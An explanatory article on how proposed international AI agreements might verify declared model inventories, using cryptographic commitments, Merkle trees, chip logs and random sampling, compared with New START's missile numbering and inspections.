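# Declared model inventories and committed weights in proposed AI treaty verification

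## What it means to declare an AI model under a treaty

A declared inventory is a list of every AI model that a state says it has or is permitted to run. Under some proposed international agreements on AI, each state would give this list to its rivals, who would check it against what the state's computers run. Because the models are closely guarded, the state would keep them and hand over cryptographic fingerprints instead. Its chips would log fingerprints of what they hold in memory, and inspectors would compare these with the declared fingerprints. Nobody has put the whole scheme into practice, but engineers have built some of the parts, while others exist only as designs.

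### Weights, copies and chips

The AI models at issue consist mostly of weights, which are numbers that training produces, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, a program runs data through the model, measures how wrong the output is and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For the largest models, it repeats this for months on thousands of chips. Running the finished model to answer a user's request, called inference, takes much less computation. The chips convert the request into numbers and multiply these by the weights, layer after layer, to produce an answer.

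A model's weights are stored in ordinary files. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a consumer drive. Anyone who has the files can copy them perfectly. An inspector can record a missile's serial number, but nothing distinguishes a model's original files from a copy.

Inspecting the chips also reveals little about which models a data centre runs. Chips multiply whatever numbers an operator loads, so a data centre can run a permitted model by day and a forbidden one at night on the same racks and power supply. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, warn that determining a data centre's use is much harder than locating it. Examining a company's public products isn't enough either, since a state could run its most worrying models without offering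 them to customers.

### Hashes and commitments

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used hash function SHA-256 takes a file of any size and returns 256 bits. In hexadecimal, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Likewise, changing the last digit of a single weight in a terabyte of weights changes the whole hash. Two parties can therefore check whether their files are identical by comparing hashes, without either showing a file. The comparison doesn't reveal whether the files are nearly identical, which is a problem because developers alter their models all the time.

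A hash also conceals a file only if nobody can guess the file. Suppose a state must fix today, and reveal next year, how many large models it holds, and everyone knows that the number lies between 1 and 100. If the state publishes the hash of "37", a rival can hash all hundred numbers in an instant and see which one matches. So the state picks a long secret random number *r* and publishes

C = H(37, r),

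the hash of the two together. C is a commitment. Next year the state reveals 37 and *r* (this is the opening), and anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

Cryptographers want a commitment to be *hiding*, so that the rival can't learn anything useful about the 37 from C without also guessing *r*. They also want it to be *binding*, so that the state can't later open C as 38. To do that, the state would need two different openings with the same hash, and finding such a pair with SHA-256 takes around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, far more than all the world's computers could manage. Guessing is a real problem for AI models, because if a state runs a model whose weights anyone can download, a plain hash of the file identifies it at once.

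The commitment fixes a file, but it doesn't establish that the file is a working model, that the state runs it, or what the model can do. A state could commit to a terabyte of random data. Other tools have to connect the committed file to the real world, and two come up often. An attestation is a statement signed by a chip about the code or data it has loaded. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true (say, that a certain model is on a committed list) without revealing anything else about the data.

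### The two parties

Computer scientists call the party that wants to show its compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. In Baker and colleagues' account, the Prover may be a company or a government, and the Verifier may be a government body or a third party. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the worst case for both. It treats them as rival states, each colluding with all its domestic companies, where the Prover tries to break the rules in secret and the Verifier tries to use inspections to steal the Prover's weights, code and data. In an agreement between two great powers, each would be both Prover and Verifier, which is why much of the engineering aims to let inspectors learn one agreed fact and nothing more.

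Cankaya also gives examples of rules such parties might adopt. States would commit to every checkpoint (a saved intermediate version of a model) and file the commitments with at least one independent body. They would run only models from an approved list, even for internal use, and a model might qualify for the list by passing a standard set of tests.

Such a scheme might work as follows. State A trains a model, computes a commitment to its weights and sends the commitment to the Verifier. Once the model passes the agreed tests, the commitment joins A's declared inventory. From then on, A's chips take snapshots of the weights in their memory at times A can't predict. For each snapshot, a chip hashes the weights, signs the hash and adds it to a log that the Verifier holds, while the weights themselves stay with A. At the end of the month, the Verifier picks one log entry in a hundred at random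 and asks A to account for each. A brings the underlying data into a sealed audit environment, an isolated set of computers that lets only an agreed answer out. These computers recompute the hashes, open the relevant commitments and check that the weights belong to a declared model. The Verifier learns "match" or "mismatch" for each entry. Meanwhile, inspectors check the data centre, counting chips and looking for unauthorised cables.

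The sequence above combines several proposals. Cankaya's design follows the same sequence but takes most of its evidence from taps on the network cables between machines, with optional snapshots of memory. It exists only on paper and was published to draw criticism.

### The covert adversary

Why would checking one entry in a hundred be enough? Cankaya's answer relies on an idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, the covert adversary, who cheats only if it can still appear compliant. Write *p* for the chance that the Verifier catches a violation, *L* for what the cheat loses when that happens and *G* for what it gains from the violation. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

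p × L > G.

Random sampling can raise *p* quickly because the Verifier needs to find only one trace. If a forbidden model leaves traces in 300 log entries and the Verifier checks a random 1% of all entries, the chance that it misses all of them is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%.

The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on *G* and *L*. If a secret model promised a decisive military advantage, *G* might be so large that even a 95% chance of exposure would not deter a state from building one. Cankaya leaves open how much covert evasion would matter and asks readers to help answer that. *L* is also uncertain. A hash can fail to match because a state cheated or because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, and a state that can plausibly blame a malfunction loses much less when the mismatch is discovered. A Verifier that treated every bug as a violation would soon destroy the agreement with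 false alarms. Cankaya proposes long testing beforehand to learn what innocent errors look like. He also proposes that the parties agree in advance on a procedure in which a state discloses more and more until the mismatch is judged to be either error or malice. No one has yet worked out that procedure in detail.

Sampling checks entries in the log, so it can't catch a model that ran on a chip with no log.

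### Correct and complete

A Verifier needs to check whether a declared inventory is correct, meaning that everything in it is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that the state left out nothing that belongs there. An inventory can be correct but incomplete, just as a tax return can be accurate in every line and still omit a bank account. The Verifier can test correctness by examining what the Prover presents. Matching those items against the list can't establish completeness, however many match, because completeness depends on what the Prover hasn't presented.

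Baker and colleagues build their whole framework on this division. To show that a state complies, they argue, a Verifier must establish that the *declared* uses of large-scale computing obey the rules and that there are no *undeclared* ones. They then split each half again:

| Subgoal | What the Verifier must establish | How a Prover might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared models and outputs came about as the Prover says | Declare one model and run another |
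| 1.B | The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require | Honestly declare a model that lacks a required approval and hope that nobody notices |
| 2.A | Declared computing clusters do no large undeclared work | Run a forbidden model on a known cluster and leave it out of the records |
| 2.B | No large undeclared clusters exist | Build a hidden data centre, or scatter the chips over many sites |

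Subgoal 1.A covers whether a declaration is correct, and subgoals 2.A and 2.B cover whether it is complete. Subgoal 1.B covers true declarations that reveal a treaty violation.

If all four claims hold, it follows that all large-scale use complies. In practice the Verifier will have only some degree of confidence in each, and a rational cheat will go for the weakest. Say the Verifier would catch 99% of violations under the first three subgoals but only 20% of hidden data centres. Then the regime as a whole catches about 20%, however elegant its cryptography. (Baker and colleagues note an exception: a state might combine small violations of several kinds, each too small to count as large-scale.)

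Baker and colleagues' framework tracks chips and infers the weights from them. Stored data takes up too little room for anyone to search a country for copies of a file, whereas thousands of AI chips need buildings and power. A list of models is therefore only as complete as the list of chips behind it, and to verify the chips they rely on six largely independent layers of evidence, from security features in the hardware to whistleblowers. One limitation is that by "large-scale" they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and they concede that a frontier model might be dangerous on far fewer. They also say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or seriously tested, and that a determined state could probably get around the hardware-based ones until research makes substantial progress.

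### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States and China have announced nothing of this kind so far. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list of results from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. One item, on AI, sets up a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. It also quotes Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". He would presumably object to an inspectorate with a list of American models.

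Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it mentions no military agreement or means of checking one. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. The two are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

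A declared inventory would do little to verify the military pledge. The pledge concerns how people use a model, and a model on the approved list could still direct a strike without human involvement. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest kind of violation to detect.

As far as the public record shows, no international agreement in force obliges a state to commit to its models. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that existing rules that identify powerful models by the amount of computation used in training depend on self-reporting, because no technical means of verifying training exists. They expect an international agreement to face the same problem at higher stakes. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, lists four non-binding options for doing better: human-led audits, software records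 that are hard to falsify, attestation by hardware and protection for whistleblowers.

The most detailed treaty language written outside government may be *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Its drafters say that they are not policymakers and describe the numbers in it as guesses. Article IV would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Before starting a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a state would have to report it to a new international agency and submit all the training code and an estimate of the computation. The state would also have to give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The run would count as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days, unless the agency asked for more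 time. Smaller runs would need no report.

On request, the state would also have to provide the agency with checkpoints, including the finished model. Article IV would therefore give the agency the weights themselves, whereas Cankaya's sample rules would give an outside body only commitments. The agency would promise to keep the weights highly secure and to tell other states nothing unless it found a violation. Having the weights makes correctness much easier to check, but handing them over requires more trust than Cankaya assumes rival states will have.

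Like Baker and colleagues, Article V approaches completeness through the chips. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, states would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. That threshold is far lower than thousands of chips, but a state could move every cluster that Article V covers and still run an undeclared copy of the 500-billion-weight model from the example above, because 15 H100s have enough memory (1.2 terabytes in total) to hold it.

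## How arms control treaties number and declare weapons

From 1994 to 2023, apart from a 14-month gap between treaties, the United States and Russia regularly exchanged inventories of their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, declaring how many each had and where they were. For most of that time, each also let the other's inspectors visit to check. Serial numbers linked entries in the inventory to particular missiles. An inventory of AI models would have to use hashes for this purpose, which are better than serial numbers in some ways and much worse in others.

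### Numbers for missiles that move

In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union began to put intercontinental missiles on trucks and trains. Satellites can count silos, but they can lose track of a truck that drives into a forest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), some Americans feared a hidden stockpile, and the United States first proposed banning mobile missiles altogether. The Soviet Union refused, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 instead limited mobile missiles and required both sides to number them.

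START's Annex 6, published as the State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, defines a unique identifier as "a non-repeating alpha-numeric production number". The missile's owner applied the number with its own technology and reported it to the other side. On missiles built after the treaty was signed, the launch canister (the tube the missile travels in) and the first stage inside it each carried a number. The owner had to report which canister went with which stage, and could never change either number.

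A state could still stamp whatever it liked on a missile, so the numbers alone proved little. Other rules made them useful by letting the other side follow a new mobile missile from the factory to the scrapyard. Each monitored assembly plant had a fence with a single gate for any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Foreign monitors stood at the gate, and the owner had to tell them each new missile's number before it left. START's notification rules, in the State Department's *Notification Protocol*, then gave the owner five days to report any later change, with the location, date and identifier. To remove a launcher from the count, the owner had to cut it up in a prescribed way.

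### New START, step by step

New START replaced START and took effect on 5 February 2011. It allowed each side up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It didn't cap non-deployed missiles, such as those in storage depots and repair shops. Monitors were no longer stationed at the factory gate, but both sides now had to number every intercontinental missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber.

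The New START inventory was a shared database that the United States and Russia first filled in March 2011. It listed every missile, launcher and bomber at each facility, along with its identifier. Each side then had to send updated figures within 30 days of the end of every six-month period. These included the total number of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025).

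Notifications kept the database current between updates. A state sent one when it moved a missile to another facility or when a missile changed from deployed to non-deployed. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk plant, and to report the missile's arrival. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026), these notices made it easier for the United States to follow the missile by satellite.

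Inspectors then checked the database against what they found at the bases. Each side could make ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections a year (State Department, 2010). Type One inspections took place at working bases for missiles, submarines or bombers. The host said how many warheads each deployed missile there carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads as long as the inspectors could still count them. Type Two inspections took place at sites that held only non-deployed weapons.

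The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* allowed inspectors at a working base to read the number on the deployed missile they had picked and on every non-deployed missile at the site, but not on the other deployed missiles. Inspectors therefore only sampled the deployed force, even under a regime that its supporters considered intrusive.

The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* gives the State Department's totals soon after the two sides extended the treaty in February 2021 as 328 inspections and 21,727 notifications. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains the inspection total. Each side used all 18 of its inspections in each of the first nine years, then made two more before the pandemic halted them in 2020. Inspections never resumed, but notifications continued until 2023, so the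 final notification total must be higher.

### A number that isn't on the list

Suppose the database lists twelve spare missiles at Base A, and inspectors find a thirteenth, numbered 4977. New START didn't cap spare missiles, so the extra one breaks no limit. But if 4977 appears nowhere in the database, the owner has broken the treaty, which required it to declare every missile.

If the database lists 4977 at Base B instead, the inspectors look for a notice that it has moved. If they find none, the notice may be late, a clerk may have made a mistake, or the owner may have stamped a declared number on a hidden missile. The annex let inspectors go straight from one site to another, so they could travel to Base B and check. A second 4977 there would suggest that one of the two missiles was undeclared.

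If missiles were not numbered, the owner could say that an extra missile at a base had arrived yesterday from somewhere else. Inspectors could disprove this only by counting every missile in the country at the same moment. Numbering lets them prove a violation by finding a single missile that is not on the declared list. A state that hides fifty missiles must therefore keep all fifty away from every place inspectors might visit, including its ordinary bases and repair shops.

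The database could reveal nothing about a missile that nobody saw. START's annex on the *Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles, and Structures* gave inspectors the right to confirm that no undeclared item was present, but only at the site they were inspecting. New START inspections likewise went to declared sites and formerly declared ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) counted 35 Russian facilities open to inspection and noted that the new treaty had dropped START's list of suspect sites, three for each side. If Russia had kept a missile in an unlisted warehouse, inspectors would have missed it whether they made 18 visits a year or 1,800. (Nuclear inspectors under other agreements do search for undeclared sites.)

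Washington's confidence that there were few such missiles came from its satellites, from 15 years of counting mobile missiles in and out of the Russian force, and from knowing that production had slowed. The Congressional Research Service put production at fewer than ten new missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s. One American monitor at Votkinsk recalled that months could pass without a missile to inspect. The United States therefore relied on what it knew about factories to judge whether the list was complete.

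### How the exchange ended

In August 2022, Russia refused an American inspection under New START. On 21 February 2023, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that he made Russia's return conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine. A week after the announcement, Russia gave formal notice and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid.

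The United States responded by withholding the same things. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four steps and describes them all as reversible. The United States held back its March data update. From 1 June it also stopped sending notifications about missiles and launchers, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and withheld data from missile tests. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's limits.

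By January 2025 the State Department could no longer determine whether Russia was keeping to the limit of 1,550 warheads. It had high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limit, but thought Russia might have exceeded it slightly during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that American intelligence reached this judgement without inspections, which suggests that satellites and similar tools can still detect a large breach, although they were less useful for detecting a small one.

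New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump called the offer a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied.

The collapse exposes a gap in the argument that assumes a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it can still appear compliant. Russia openly stopped cooperating with the inspection rules, and the immediate treaty penalty was that the United States stopped too. A state could leave a model inventory in the same way, by switching off the logs or refusing to open its commitments. The Verifier would know at once that something had changed, but its list of models would go out of date much faster than a list of missiles.

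### From missiles to weights

A hash has an advantage over a number that a missile's owner chooses and stamps on it, because the contents of a file determine its hash. A state can't give an undeclared model the hash of a declared one, as long as something trustworthy computes the hash. If the rules required the state to declare every set of weights it loaded, an unlisted hash in a chip's log would therefore be evidence in much the same way as missile 4977.

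Numbering is harder to apply to AI models because they can be copied. A missile's number belongs to one object, which can't be at two bases at once, but all copies of a model have the same hash. Finding that hash in two data centres therefore isn't evidence of cheating, and inspectors can't use it to tell how many copies exist. If a treaty restricted a model to certain buildings, a copy anywhere else would be a violation, even if the original never left its permitted building.

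Removing a model from the list fails for the same reason. According to the State Department, the United States removed six Minuteman III missiles from its count in 2024, three of them by launching them in tests. A launched missile no longer exists, but a state that deletes a model in front of inspectors shows only that it has deleted that copy.

Movement is hard to police as well. Forty-eight hours' notice helps when a missile has to leave a known factory by road or rail, but the one-terabyte model from the earlier example would cross a 100-gigabit-per-second cable in 80 seconds, unseen by satellites. New START also restricted movement at a site before an inspection, so that the host couldn't remove a missile while the inspectors were on their way. But an operator can overwrite a chip's memory in seconds, which is a strong reason to record snapshots at random moments beforehand instead of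 relying on what inspectors find when they arrive. Cankaya's taps on network cables are the closest equivalent to the monitors at the Votkinsk factory gate, though far less traffic passed through that gate.

New START forbade any change to an identifier, but a model's hash changes whenever its developer adjusts the weights. Filing the new hashes would be easy, since a computer could file thousands a day and New START's 21,727 notifications averaged about six a day over ten years. But inspectors couldn't tell from a new hash alone whether it reflected a trivial correction or a different model, whereas they already learn a good deal about a missile from its type.

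Several parts of the regime carry over to AI. A state can notify the Verifier of a model before running it. It would probably want to hand over a cryptographic commitment instead of a readable declaration, since its rival could read what it declared in New START's database. Some researchers have proposed encrypted declarations for warheads for the same reason. The parties can keep a standing forum for disputes, as New START did. They can also use random sampling, which may work better on logs than it did on missiles. If a state with 500 deployed missiles secretly puts extra warheads on 50 of them, inspectors who pick ten missiles at random in a year have a 65% chance of choosing at least one of the 50 (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). If the state overloads only five, the chance falls to about 10%. A Verifier with digital logs could check far more than ten entries.

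Small violations would matter more under an AI treaty than under New START. In 2010 the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, concluded that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating" under New START, and the Obama administration argued that the United States could answer any large attempt by adding warheads of its own. Five missiles carrying more warheads than declared would hardly change the nuclear balance, but one undeclared AI model might matter a great deal because its owner could copy it onto every chip they had.

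Treaties can also provide for challenge inspections, which a party demands when it has a specific suspicion. These should work reasonably well for AI, since inspectors would still be visiting physical sites, such as buildings full of chips. Treaties have differed in who carries out verification. At a research sprint run by Uppsala University in April 2026, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues analysed 99 verification mechanisms from just over thirty arms control agreements concluded between 1959 and 2015. *Who Watches?* reports that in bilateral agreements the parties themselves did the inspecting in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In multilateral agreements they did so in only 53%, and international bodies did the rest. Those bodies handled 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms, although they ran only 21% of all mechanisms.

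Thirteen is a small number, and the pattern doesn't prove that international bodies inspect better. Still, an accused state might well blame a mismatch in a log on its rival's malice. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as political. They want a new inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty and think that bilateral exchanges won't be enough. Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee laboratories, and build the international body over time. The precedents point to mutual inspection for an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

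Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn that states tend not to demand a challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspect. They propose that anomalies in computing data trigger these inspections automatically. An unlisted hash in a chip's log could be such a trigger, because software can detect it before any government has to decide whether to make an accusation.

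## How a list of models can be committed without being shown

New START let each side read the other's entries in a shared database, but a weaker state might consider that too dangerous. American plans for disarming North Korea asked it to list its nuclear weapons, factories and storage sites, and the United States could have used the same list to choose bombing targets if the talks collapsed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposed that North Korea commit to the whole list at the start and reveal it site by site as the talks progressed. The commitment would be a single hash of 256 or 512 bits, short enough for North Korea's diplomats to bring to the first meeting on a piece of paper.

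Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, had already suggested a similar scheme for warheads. They argued that a state should commit early, even if it opens none of the commitments for years, because it could later use them to show a weapon's history. Both schemes exist only as designs. Most of the 2019 design would carry over to a list of AI models, but it relies on a map, and models have no location.

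### One hash for a whole country

The 2019 design uses a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. Take a list of four sites. The state hashes each site's entry to get h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>, h<sub>3</sub> and h<sub>4</sub>, the leaves of the tree. It hashes these in pairs,

h<sub>12</sub> = H(h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>) and h<sub>34</sub> = H(h<sub>3</sub>, h<sub>4</sub>),

then hashes the two results together to get the root, H(h<sub>12</sub>, h<sub>34</sub>). It publishes only the root.

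To prove later that site 4 was on the list, the state reveals the entry for site 4 along with h<sub>3</sub> and h<sub>12</sub>. The Verifier hashes the entry to get h<sub>4</sub>, combines it with h<sub>3</sub>, combines the result with h<sub>12</sub>, and checks that this gives the root. The Verifier learns nothing about the other sites, as long as each entry includes a secret random number, or salt. Doubling the length of the list adds only one hash to the proof.

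With an ordinary Merkle tree, North Korea could prove that a site was on its list but not that a site was missing, since the site might be in an unopened leaf. Philippe and colleagues solved this by laying a grid over the country, from 37.5 to 43.5 degrees north and from 124 to 131 degrees east. The grid has a point at every minute (a sixtieth of a degree, or about a mile), which makes 420 × 360 = 151,200 points. Each coordinate fits in nine binary digits, so every point has an 18-bit key. Each digit determines a left or right turn between the root and a leaf, so each point has exactly one possible leaf.

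Every grid point gets a leaf, even where there is nothing to declare. Philippe and colleagues expected North Korea to have 100 to 200 relevant sites, so well over 99% of the leaves would be commitments to "no site here". If American satellites spotted suspicious trucks, the United States could send the coordinates and ask North Korea to open the leaf for that location. If the leaf listed a site, inspectors could visit it later. If it was empty, North Korea would have proved only that it declared nothing there, and inspectors would need a special inspection to check whether there really was nothing. North Korea must commit to all 151,200 answers before it knows which ones the United States will ask for, so it risks being caught if it leaves out a site.

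### Layers, dates and chains

A state can also open a single entry in stages. In the sample entry for a weapons store, the outer message gives the facility's type, coordinates and status, along with the hash of an inner message. The inner message, which needs its own salt, gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could open the outer message during negotiations and keep the inner one sealed until just before an inspection.

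The outer message also includes a random number from an outside party. North Korea can't know this number in advance, so if it receives the number on 1 March and hands over the root on 8 March, it must have computed the root during that week. The information inside the commitment could still be years old.

For regular declarations, the state would sign each new root together with a hash of its previous signed declaration. To alter January's list in June, it would have to alter every later declaration too, and its rival would already have copies. This chain would be useful for a list of models because a state could easily delete every copy of a model, but it could not remove the entry it committed to in January.

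### A passport for every warhead

Philippe and colleagues assumed a freeze, under which North Korea would agree not to move weapons between sites. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, designed a system for weapons that do move. Each warhead has a "Warhead Passport", a chain of entries. The state adds an entry whenever it moves, repairs or dismantles the warhead, with fields such as time, location, status and operation. It salts and hashes each field separately, builds a small Merkle tree from the results and sends the root to its rival. One field contains the root of the warhead's previous entry. Because this field is also salted and hashed, the rival can't tell which warhead an update concerns.

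With each root, the state sends a zero-knowledge proof that the update obeys the treaty's rules. In one of Perry and Zhukov's examples, the rules give Russia 72 to 80 hours to move a warhead by rail from Trekhgorny to Komsomolsk-na-Amure, and a blizzard holds up the train for a day. Russia can't prove that the trip stayed within that time, so it flags an exception and reveals only the fields that explain the delay. The United States can accept the explanation or refer the matter to a joint commission.

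Each side can also ask the other to open chosen fields of old entries, and may be able to infer more than those fields contain. If the United States reveals that an update concerned a warhead's maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas, and opens the link to the previous entry, Russia can infer from the treaty's rules that the previous entry listed the warhead as inactive and already at Pantex. A state that agreed to similar rules for AI models would need to work out in advance what opening each field would reveal about its other entries.

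Perry and Zhukov's team built a prototype and demonstrated it to the State Department in 2023. On a rented cloud machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, preparing and generating the proof for one update took about 37 minutes, and checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. The proof was 384 bytes, and the team estimates that 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would need about 22.3 gigabytes of storage. Proving updates at that rate would take about 260 such machines running around the clock, which is a modest expense for a nuclear-armed state.

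The proofs show that the entries obey the rules, but not that a warhead is at the location listed in its entry. For that, Perry and Zhukov rely on each country's own stockpile database. They argue that a government has good reason to keep its database accurate, since false records could cause it to lose track of a weapon. The argument is weaker for AI, because a company that leaves a checkpoint out of its records can still find the file.

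### What goes into a model's entry

Baker and colleagues expect declarations to cover weights, training and usage data, training code and some intermediate results. Under Cankaya's sample rules, states would also commit to scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. An entry for a model could follow the passport's layout, with a separately salted field for each part:

| Field | Contents | When the state commits to it |
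|---|---|---|
| Weights | Merkle root of the weights, in an agreed order and number format | At every checkpoint |
| Tokenizer | The table that converts text into numbers for the model | Before training, and after any change |
| Surrounding software | Inference code, standing instructions, tools | Before use, and after any change |
| Training record | Code, data and settings | Before training, with additions at every checkpoint |
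| Metadata | Date, training step, computation used so far, root of the parent checkpoint's entry | At every checkpoint |

The parties would have to specify the number format, because storing the same model in a different format changes its hash. For example, the number 0.1 is stored as 3DCD in bfloat16 and 2E66 in float16, two common two-byte formats. Storing the layers in a different order also changes the hash. *OVIG* (2026), a design for checking AI training, numbers the pieces of a model before hashing them into a Merkle tree, so that nobody can rearrange them. If each piece is one megabyte, a terabyte of weights makes a tree with a million leaves. The state could then open one piece and keep the rest sealed, a property that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses to check a model's answers.

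An inventory seems better with separate fields for the weights, the software and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) than with one hash covering everything. With a single hash, an inspector couldn't tell a corrected typo in the system prompt from a replacement of the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests having secure hardware hash the weights and inference code, to show that a state tested the same model it trained and deployed. It estimates that this method is one to four years from being ready. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses one hash for the base model and its adapter (a small set of added weights) but keeps the system prompt separate.

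Committing to the training code and data before the run begins prevents the state from tailoring the record to the result. But the timing of commitments can reveal secrets. If a new root arrives every hour for three months and then stops, the rival knows how long the training run lasted. To avoid this, the state could send roots on a fixed schedule and add dummy entries when it has nothing to declare.

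A state that committed to every checkpoint would have a long list, since 500 training runs with 2,000 checkpoints each make a million entries. A tree with 20 levels has room for 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 leaves, so proving that one checkpoint is on the list takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, plus the opened fields. The state could instead hand over all million leaf hashes, which would total only 32 megabytes, but then its rival would know exactly how many entries it had.

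### Proving that a model is absent

The state could place each model in a binary tree according to the hash of its weights. The hash's 256 bits can serve as 256 left or right turns from the root, which gives every possible model exactly one leaf. This works better than numbering the entries from 1 to 1,000,000, because opening entry 4,711 to show that it isn't a certain model doesn't show whether that model is among the other 999,999.

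No computer could store 2<sup>256</sup> leaves, but nearly all of them are empty, and the parties can agree in advance on a standard hash for each size of empty branch. If a million models are scattered at random, most branches are empty below about the twentieth level, so a proof still needs only about 20 other hashes. But the level at which branches become empty reveals roughly how many models the state has declared. For grids too large for their own method, Philippe and colleagues point to zero-knowledge sets, a 2003 construction that hides even the number of entries.

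Suppose State B suspects that State A has stolen one of its models. B sends A the model's hash, and A proves that the corresponding leaf is empty. If one of A's chips later logs that hash, A can't pretend that it had declared the model all along. (A could change one weight to give the stolen copy a new hash, which is a separate problem.)

This works only for a hash that B already has. The Verifier has to get the hash from a source such as a published model, a chip's log or a leak. An American analyst can ask about any place in North Korea without knowing what is there, and 151,200 questions would cover the whole country. There are 2<sup>256</sup> possible hashes, which is too many to ask about, and satellites can't photograph a hash. A secret model that has never run on a logged chip also has an empty leaf, but the Verifier doesn't know which leaf to ask about.

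A grid of chips and hours would work more like the map. With 100,000 declared chips and 8,760 hours in a year, the state would fill in 876 million leaves. Each leaf would commit to which models, if any, one chip held during one hour. The Verifier could choose any chip and hour without knowing anything about the state's models, and each proof would take 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Cankaya's design includes a looser version, where the Prover can label stretches of recorded network traffic with their claimed contents. The grid wouldn't cover chips that the state hadn't declared.

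### The trouble with salts

If a state lists plain hashes of its models, a Verifier who has a model's file can hash it and look for the result in the list. A rival can do the same with openly published models to learn which ones the state runs. Even without the file, the rival can recognise a secret model whenever the same hash appears again.

Salting prevents this, but then a Verifier who has the exact file can't find its entry without the state's help. Also, if a model's position in the tree depended on a random number that the state chose, the state could put the model anywhere, so an empty leaf would not prove that the model was absent from the list.

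One compromise is to compute each position from the weight hash and a single secret key. With a verifiable random function, the state can prove that it computed a position correctly without revealing the key. The Verifier can ask about any hash it has, but it can't test thousands of published models without the state's help, and the treaty could limit the number of questions. Anyone who stole the key could test as many models as they liked, so the state would have to guard it carefully. The Warhead Passport has a similar weakness, because each country derives all its salts from one long-term key.

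### Two nations' hash functions

The United States and Russia each fear that the other's standard hash function has a hidden flaw. Perry and Zhukov therefore use both, SHA-256 from the United States and GOST R 34.11-94 from Russia, and put the two results side by side:

H(x) = H<sub>US</sub>(x) || H<sub>RU</sub>(x)

A cheat could open a commitment in two ways only by finding two different entries whose hashes match under both functions, so the commitment stays binding as long as either function is sound. An agreement with China could pair SHA-256 with SM3, the Chinese standard. Each produces a 32-byte hash, so the 640-byte proof would grow to 1,280 bytes.

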